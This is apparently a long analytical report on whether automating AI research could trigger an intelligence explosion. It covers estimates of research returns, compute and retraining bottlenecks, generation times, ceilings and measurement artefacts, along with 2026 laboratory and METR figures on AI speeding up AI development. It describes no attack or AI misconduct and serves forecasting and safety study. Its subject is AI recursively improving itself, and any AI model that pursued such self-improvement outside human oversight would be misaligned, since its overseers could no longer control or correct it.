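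Efficiency returns have a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 and are above 1 in 56% of the draws. Capability returns have a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 and are above 1 in 85% of the draws. Both are above 1 in 49% of the draws, only capability returns are in 37%, only efficiency returns are in 7%, and neither is in the remaining 7%.

The return to capability has a central value of 3.45, but its median in the simulation is only 2.01, because the ranges for σ and the task-length exponent extend much further below their central values than above them. Efficiency is still the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws.

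Efficiency growth accounts for so much of the uncertainty because its range is wide and the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so a modest change in the growth rate is enough to change the result. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Capability returns are usually far enough above 1 that a mistake in one of their inputs would not change the result. Learning all five other inputs would remove only 24% of the uncertainty, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine.

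The 49% is the share of draws that meet both conditions when the ranges are chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion, and other ranges would also be reasonable. For instance, dropping the lowest of the four efficiency measurements would raise the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 70%, and the share that meet both conditions to roughly 60%. The data are also noisy and come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

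The simulation also omits some factors that could cause or prevent an explosion. It leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could make an explosion less likely. It could also underestimate the chance of an explosion because it assumes that people always have some research left to do and treats AI with better research judgment than any person as merely more efficient. A forecaster can conclude from the 49% that the historical data fit either outcome about equally well, but needs other evidence to estimate the probability of an explosion.

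### How large and how fast an explosion could be

Tadepalli counts any self-sustaining acceleration as an explosion, however slowly it builds up. The usual meaning, years of progress in months, is much more demanding. Davidson and Houlden try to estimate the size and speed of an explosion by combining a range for r with guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They think there is about a 60% chance that, after full automation, software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same time.

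The estimated limits on software progress are the weakest part of Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Readers criticized the inputs as guesswork, and one author largely agreed. The estimate of how far software could go beyond the efficiency of the human brain came from asking various people to guess and having others review the results. The author accepted that the true uncertainty is much larger than the simulation allows for, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions.

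*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster scenario, based on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The growth equation shows how much that depends on r. The table shows how much software would have to improve for progress to become ten times faster than at the start. It assumes that AI does all the research, λ is 0.7, and efficiency at first doubles every six months, roughly the pace Forethought reported in 2025.

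| r | Doublings of efficiency needed | Total gain in efficiency | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 72 | nearly 10^22-fold | 14 years |
| 1.2 | 28 | about 370 million-fold | 5.8 years |
| 1.9 | 10 | about 1,000-fold | 2.2 years |

All three times are longer than a year and a half, so the scenario from Chan and colleagues must assume a quicker start, less duplicated effort or both. A quicker start is plausible, because handing the research to AI could itself speed it up sharply, but it would not change the efficiency gain each row requires. At an r of 1.9, software has to become a thousand times more efficient, a large but imaginable gain. At an r of 1.07, it has to become nearly 10^22 times more efficient, and it would surely reach its limits long before that.

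An r just above 1 therefore has nearly the same practical effect as an r just below it. On the same assumptions, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 4.4 years at r = 1.07 and 5.9 years at r = 0.93. In Tadepalli's simulation, the first would count as an explosion, provided that capability kept up, and the second as a failure. For judging whether years of progress could fit into months, the chance that r is above about 1.5 and the speed of the first doubling matter more than whether the central estimate is above or below 1.

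### Testing the weak points

The most serious doubt about these estimates is whether past gains in efficiency came from ideas or from growth in compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose study produced the lowest of the four efficiency figures, retrained older language-model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models get larger contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

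The larger factor still required good ideas, but they would have helped far less if training runs had stayed small. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would presumably improve more slowly than it has in the past.

The 0.09 is probably too low to use as a forecast. The leading laboratories already have enormous amounts of compute, so a new idea that works only at large scale could still help them even if they bought no more chips. The right figure for an explosion with fixed compute probably lies between 0.09 and the other three, but nobody has measured it. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates could fall by about two thirds, to below 1, if scarce compute also slows experiments.

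The inference prices have a similar problem. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, for instance by training a small model for much longer than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut running costs about tenfold. Adjusting the fall in prices for cheaper hardware does not obviously remove this effect, so the 1.17 may also include some growth in compute.

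Small samples mainly affect the estimate of capability returns. Tadepalli fits the power law to the 96 tasks that people have actually completed under METR's timing, and only 15 of those took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while the research projects that AI would have to take over can last months. The result depends heavily on where the fit begins. Including tasks above one hour, rather than only those above four, lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. Capability returns then fall from 3.45 to about 1.4, which is still enough for an explosion but no longer by a comfortable margin.

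METR's tasks are also tidier than real research. They have a clear scope, are scored automatically and need little outside context. If AI improves more slowly at vague, open-ended work, the automated share will grow more slowly than one would predict from the horizons. The assumption that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon looks especially doubtful for research, where deciding what to try next may take an expert five minutes and still be one of the hardest things to automate.

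All the estimates also assume that r will stay near its past value. Some of the easiest gains can happen only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Researchers have already done both. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than before, r will fall. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may instead have accelerated progress, but Ho and Whitfill could not detect this because they had only an average growth rate for efficiency and had to assume it was constant. Ord's objection to extrapolating from a limited range is especially strong here, because the records cover at most about a decade and an explosion would go far beyond them.

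The history also provides little evidence about how much greater intelligence helps research, since most of these estimates measure only efficiency. If smarter AI is much better at research than a larger number of ordinary AIs, the true returns could be higher than any figure in the table of published estimates. But intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency, in which case an r that measured gains in intelligence would be lower.

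Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research, which would settle much of the argument about the denominator. Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each group improves the software, or test whether ideas that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They do not expect these experiments to resolve the debate, partly because a full-scale test would need a training run as large as those of the leading laboratories, which few organizations could pay for.

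## Checking for obstacles to a fast takeoff

An r above 1 would mean that the growing difficulty of research cannot stop an explosion on its own, but other obstacles still could. The standard growth equation assumes that research needs only researchers, that every improvement takes effect at once, and that AI can improve forever. Real laboratories need computing power for experiments and months to train a new model, and they may eventually run out of improvements to make. An obstacle that adds ten years to a takeoff would rule out an explosion but make little difference to whether superintelligence arrives by 2115, 89 years away. A forecaster therefore has to check how each obstacle affects the two events separately.

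### Compute for experiments

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion often point out that machine learning is experimental. Researchers can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so they have to test it, which uses compute. If a laboratory gained a million AI researchers but no new chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. As Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the objection, careful planning could get more out of each experiment for a while. But each new idea would need more experiments as the easy ones ran out, so progress would slow if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

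How serious this is depends on how well extra researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here σ applies to researchers and compute, rather than to different research tasks as Tadepalli's did. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, just as each taxi needs one driver. Above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. Between 0 and 1, extra researchers help, but the amount of compute limits how fast progress can go.

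The usual formula, with equal weight on the two inputs, is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labor, and all three equal 1 today. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. With K still at 1, the pace approaches but never exceeds 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's pace.

| σ | Maximum speed of progress with today's compute |
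|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the present pace |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | about 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

Economists' estimates of σ for other kinds of production range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one for US manufacturing is 0.7. If an explosion means three years of progress in six months, it requires a sixfold speed-up. A σ of 0.7 would rule out such a speed-up, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were.

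Whitfill and Wu show how the condition for growth to accelerate without limit depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as in the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is compute's weight in research. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about two thirds, which raises the threshold for r to 3. If σ is below 1, unlimited acceleration is possible only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

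### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu then estimate σ for AI laboratories from the way four companies responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs fixed proportions should leave the ratio alone. This gives the equation:

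ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is average pay and p is the price of a unit of compute. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by a factor of 2^σ.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Staff numbers come from a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Pay comes from company accounts where these exist and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Research compute is the weakest figure. A news report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company and year.

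This first version gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and compute look like very good substitutes. The second version assumes that the relevant measure of compute is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

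The same history can support both answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that pay doubles, the price of a unit of compute falls by three quarters, and training runs become 1,000 times larger. Relative to staff, compute then costs one eighth as much, but a full-scale experiment costs 125 times as much. Suppose also that companies spend a much larger share of their budgets on compute than before. If we count what they buy in units of compute, they have bought more of something that became cheaper, so they are substituting it for staff. If we count it in full-scale experiments, they are spending more on something that became more expensive, which suggests that they cannot do without it.

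Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have left σ unchanged, but σ changed completely. Calculating compute prices differently also lowers the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89. The second estimate has a worse problem, which is that research compute is fixed at a third of training compute throughout the data, so the number of full-scale experiments is the same for every company in every year. The data therefore contain no variation in the input that the second version is meant to test, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

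### Why compute may matter less than it seems

Forethought argues that σ is probably higher in AI research than in manufacturing. Economists usually estimate it from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also count only additional workers, not workers who become smarter or think faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around an abundant input. Fast-thinking AI might reorganize a laboratory in weeks.

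More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the scale of the largest models count, and that their number stays fixed because those models grow too. Forethought's best argument is its reply that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero, but weak evidence on whether σ is 0.7 or 1.2.

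*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports the same side with a thought experiment about a laboratory that has today's total compute but far fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should also expect one with far more and faster researchers to make much more. The two effects need not be the same size, though. In the formula above, with σ at about 0.7, cutting research labor to a tenth reduces the pace to a quarter, while increasing labor tenfold multiplies the pace by only about 2.4.

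Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hardly affect the early stages of an explosion and would become a serious limit only after research labor had grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought tentatively puts the chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year at 10% to 40%. Much of this depends on its judgment that a maximum speed below 30 times today's is rather implausible. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were more cautious. They expected experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labor, and thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

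Scarce compute could therefore prevent a software intelligence explosion or stop it early. But it is a poor reason to doubt that superhuman AI will exist by 2115, because the supply of chips will not stay fixed for 89 years. In the formula, doubling compute doubles the maximum speed.

### Training each new model from scratch

Training time is a possible obstacle to a fast takeoff because each improvement might have to wait for a new training run, which took about three months for a leading model in 2025. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not block it, because laboratories can use efficiency gains to shorten training.

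Forethought's central guess is that software efficiency must double five times before the pace of research doubles. The growth equation gives the same number when r is 1.4, with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a laboratory must also halve training time. This takes one more doubling of efficiency, which halves the compute needed to train an equally good model and so halves the time. The pace of the cycle therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. If r were only 1.07, the number of doublings would rise from about 22 to 23. Retraining makes a large difference only in the most extreme scenarios, such as one where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency.

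A simple simulation gives longer delays. It assumes that AI takes over research suddenly, when software is already improving about ten times faster than it did in 2025. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
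| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delays are longer here because the laboratory starts with slow training runs, whereas in the first calculation it had already shortened them while automation was spreading. Neither calculation includes improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run an existing model, and these could speed up the loop. The need for retraining is a good reason to doubt an explosion that lasts a few weeks, but it makes little difference to a forecast for 2115.

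### The shortest possible round

Training takes up only part of each round of self-improvement. Ord calls the length of the whole round the generation time, and shows that it determines whether AI could become infinitely capable on a definite date. The standard equation predicts that it will for any r above 1, because the equation treats improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in steps, since a better AI has to exist before it can help build the next one.

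Suppose that each round increases AI's ability by the square of its present level, which is a very generous rule. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which takes two and a half years if each round lasts six months. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after only six months. The stepwise version never reaches it, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true whenever there is a minimum length for each round, however short. Growth can still be faster than any exponential, as it is in this example.

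Growth can reach infinity only if the rounds get shorter so quickly that their total length stays finite. Ord illustrates this with a version of Solomonoff's model in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. Each round doubles chip speed, so the next round takes half as long. Rounds of 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, and so on, add up to 4 years. The table compares this series with one in which no round can take less than three months.

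| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum round | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |

The two series are indistinguishable for the first 3.75 years. After that, the one with a minimum settles into ordinary exponential growth, which is still fast at 16-fold a year.

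Rounds can also keep getting shorter, but too slowly for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year, the second takes half a year, the third takes a third of a year, and so on, then a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4, and the total has no upper limit. The size of each improvement matters much less. If infinitely many rounds did fit into a finite time, AI could reach any level even if the gains shrank each round, as long as they didn't shrink too quickly.

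Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips may take decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. An AI can rewrite, within seconds, the software that gives it tools and instructions, but that changes only a small part of the system and would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. He therefore finds it plausible that progress will speed up as AI takes over the work from people, continue at a fast exponential rate once generation times cannot get any shorter, and finally level off.

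A minimum generation time can still make an explosion harder. If the efficiency of AI software normally doubles every six months, three years of progress means six doublings, or a 64-fold gain. If each generation takes three months, fitting that gain into six months would require each generation to be eight times as efficient as the last. If each generation takes one month, a doubling per generation would be enough.

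### Ceilings

Self-improvement also ends if there is nothing left to improve. Ord points out that this could happen long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence itself, though forecasters often imagine it happening only there. At those limits, even a perfect reasoner would still have to run experiments and could not predict chaotic systems. An explosion could stop earlier because the energy of a single star may limit how intelligent a system can be. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network may fall far short of the best possible program. Training data leave out a lot that people know but never write down. The AI that starts the process may also have weaknesses that it cannot overcome.

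Some writers think AI could not become much more capable than humans because much of the world is unpredictable. Weather forecasts get less reliable with every extra day, and more intelligence cannot replace missing measurements. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts these limits but finds no sign that people are close to them. In a forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead, often without special knowledge of the subject. If people differ this much, an AI could presumably predict better than the best of them.

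Only the lower ceilings matter for a forecast. An intelligence explosion that relied on neural networks and existing data might end within a year, well short of superintelligence, because there would be no time to develop alternatives. By 2115 there would have been plenty of time, so only a low ceiling on every approach could prevent superhuman AI.

### Explosions that depend on the scale

An apparent explosion may also come from the way people measure AI. Suppose an AI's error rate on a set of tasks falls steadily from 4% to 3%, 2%, 1% and then zero. The average number of tasks between errors rises from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. The AI has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks, without any sudden change. Ord compares this to an early description of black holes in which a quantity became infinite at the edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from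 their choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. It could rise to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, even if the same AI still learned slowly or lacked originality. An infinite time horizon would therefore not show that AI had become infinitely intelligent, or even that it matched people at everything. A rising growth rate also doesn't mean that a measure will reach infinity by some date. A measure that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on would eventually outgrow every exponential but remain finite on every date.

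Changing the scale can even turn exponential growth into a straight line. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Ord shows that the test for reaching infinity in finite time gives the same answer on both scales, whereas the test for faster-than-exponential growth may not. Forecasters should therefore be suspicious of a claimed explosion that appears on only one measure, and check whether AI's other abilities have also improved.

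### Whether a small group could do it alone

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about self-improvement. Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and becomes able to dominate most industries. He argues that few investors would believe this plan, and asks why it should be more believable with AI in place of the tools.

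Hanson's real example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without ever becoming dramatically more productive than other teams. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

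Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not because of this factor, together with the fact that earlier successes help win later ones. Hanson did not see why AI should have more of this advantage than a team of people with good tools.

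The difference seems real, because a better mouse saved Engelbart's engineers some time but left them to do the thinking, whereas a better AI researcher does more of the research itself. Hanson's argument is still strong against the idea that one small group will suddenly leave everyone else behind. It is weaker against an intelligence explosion in general, because AI progress could accelerate across a whole industry whose members copy each other's insights. Hanson also accepts that tools improving one another have changed the world economy's growth rate before, though no more than three times in human history.

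### Slowing growth in the wider economy

Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* extends the argument to everything that AI depends on. If a million times as many agents suddenly began to write better software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottleneck. Improving those means improving the whole economy, which people and machines already work on together. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who observes that Intel has long used its own chips to design faster ones. Intel's growth has slowed despite decades of this self-improvement.

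Vinding adds that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth declined slightly. Many engines and power plants already achieve 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so engineers can double their efficiency only a couple more times. He grants that the economy's growth rate has jumped in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt another jump.

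Intel is a limited precedent because people did most of the thinking there throughout, which kept the feedback weak. A company's sales growth also depends on how many customers are left, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the company could improve its products. Past economic growth is a limited precedent too, because the figures come from a time when computers could not replace researchers.

In response to the point about factories and energy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid technological advances would make industry grow explosively too. It also suggests a formula for combining thinking with physical inputs in research, in which thinking has a weight of about 0.7 because roughly 70% of research spending goes to labor. Under this formula, a thousandfold increase in thinking alone would raise total research effort about 126-fold. However, the formula sets σ at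 1, which assumes that physical inputs never impose a maximum speed, and that assumption is a large part of what Vinding disputes.

His objection is most convincing for abilities that need machines in the physical world. AI might improve explosively at mathematics and programming while construction and energy production grow only a little faster than before. That would delay the automation of physical work by years or decades, so forecasters who include such work in their definition of superhuman AI should allow for the delay.

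### Is the evidence good enough?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a 2022 working paper, the philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may come close to human intelligence. But he argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect its intelligence to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that deserves a very low probability until someone provides extraordinary evidence for it.

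Thorstad objects that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. In his model of an intelligence explosion, Bostrom assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, and he cites the steady doubling of computing power as support. But the research needed to sustain that doubling grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

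These criticisms of Chalmers and Bostrom are fair, but the figure for chips does not support Thorstad's argument. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled about four times. Dividing the two gives an r of about 5. So one of the best-known cases of ideas getting harder to find had returns far above the threshold for acceleration. Rising difficulty is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion, and a forecaster has to measure how fast the difficulty rises. The example does not show that chip progress was about to explode, because each new generation also required expensive factories and took years to develop.

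Thorstad's most interesting point is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The gains look linear partly because of the choice of scale, as the Elo example shows. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially, although it has the limitations Ord describes.

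He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, just as leaving a tenth of research tasks to people could limit the speed-up to tenfold. But Ord considers even a tenfold speed-up dangerous, because AI would make a decade of progress every year even if the growth curve kept its shape. An explosion that compressed ten years into one and then ran out of improvements could still leave governments and companies very little time to respond.

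Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore much stronger against a long explosion than against a short one, and it is weaker still as a reason to doubt superhuman AI by 2115. He notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. He considers this too slow for an explosion, but it is easily fast enough to reach superhuman AI by 2115.

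### Effects on the two events

| Obstacle | An intelligence explosion | Superhuman AI by 2115 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Could prevent a software explosion if σ is well below 1, or end it early if σ is only slightly below 1 | Slows progress, but more chips raise the maximum speed |
| Retraining | Makes a sudden explosion two to three times longer and a gradual one about 20% longer | Almost no effect |
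| Minimum generation time | Rules out infinity in finite time, but allows growth faster than exponential | Almost no effect unless each round takes many years |
| Ceilings | End an explosion, perhaps before superintelligence | Prevent it only if they are low and apply to every approach |
| Misleading scales | Can make steady progress look like an explosion | Can make judges think AI has passed a threshold when it has not |
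| Need for a large community of innovators | Makes a sudden lead by one small group unlikely, but allows an explosion across an industry | Almost no effect |
| Factories, energy and slow economic growth | Could confine an explosion to software and intellectual work | Delay it, mainly if the definition includes physical work |
| Lack of evidence for sustained acceleration | Lowers the probability of a long explosion much more than that of a short one | Lowers the probability slightly, since steady growth may be enough |

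## Comparing the model with what AI laboratories report

The simplest form of the growth equation describes a laboratory in which AI does all the research. No laboratory has reached that point yet, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released figures on how much of the work AI now does. Staff from the evaluator METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether its progress had sped up. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether an intelligence explosion is starting, but it is easy to misread because the figures measure different things.

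### Four quantities

A report that AI is speeding up AI research may refer to any of these:

- The share of code that AI writes. At Anthropic, according to Chan and colleagues, this rose from a few percent of approved code in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.
- The share of research tasks that AI completes, with or without human help.
- The speed-up of researchers, meaning how much more they get done with AI than without it.
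- The speed-up of AI progress, meaning how much faster models improve than they used to. The definition of an intelligence explosion refers only to this quantity.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and AI learns to do five weeks' worth of it instantly. If the rest takes as long as before, the project now takes five weeks. Research has doubled in speed, and making AI even better at its half of the work cannot raise the speed any further. In general, if AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people did, the speed-up is:

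1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If AI does half the work five times as fast, research goes 1.67 times as fast.

By the same arithmetic, AI could write a large share of the code and still speed up AI progress only modestly. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI now does 80% of that coding instantly, AI has removed 40% of the work, so researchers are 1.67 times as fast. With λ = 0.7, AI progress is only about 1.4 times as fast because some effort is duplicated. A shortage of compute for experiments could reduce this speedup further.

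Anthropic has also reported an eightfold rise in code output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reasoned that if Anthropic's researchers spent half their time on other work, and research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the output of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the proportions are not fixed or that much of the new code is useless. According to METR (2026), either coding became at least 23 times faster but extra code is worth little, or coding sped up less but extra code is worth a lot.

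The two possibilities have similar implications for researchers. If each researcher produces eight times as much code, the formula used earlier for compute and labor, with equal weights on code and other work, gives a researcher speed-up of 2.6 to 2.9 for any σ between 0.3 and 2. This assumes that a line of code written by AI is as useful as one written by a person, which is doubtful. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

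### Tasks that AI completes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that its agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have needed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users.

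The 46% success rate covers only tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to agents, so it doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. The researchers presumably keep back many tasks that they expect an agent to fail. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability, so its doubling since March may understate the improvement.

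OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, shows that agents still needed help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

That report also measured how much researchers use AI. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August, and $2,400 by the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. These are inputs to research, and nobody knows how many agent-days are worth one day of a good researcher's time. Experiments per active experimenter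 reached a record in August, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

Anthropic's figure is closer to the s in the formula. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work it cannot finish alone, or smaller, because people spend time checking its output.

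### How much faster researchers work

In a survey of researchers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference may arise because people use AI partly for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as making an extra chart or tidying a script. On one question about value, respondents estimated an increase of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

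Such answers are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

A controlled trial, in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, avoids relying on their impressions. METR (2026) ran one but decided that the results were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed many of the people whom AI helps most and made the measured speed-up too low. This problem grows as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

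### Whether AI progress has sped up

In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He also said it had helped speed up the company's releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here includes AI that only helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much lower standard than an intelligence explosion.

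The remark does not show that models are improving faster than before. In the growth equation, a laboratory needs more and more research labor to keep progress steady, and AI could be supplying much of that extra labor without speeding progress up. More frequent releases do not prove that progress has sped up either, because each new model may improve less on the last.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. Their main measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October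 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the central figure, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

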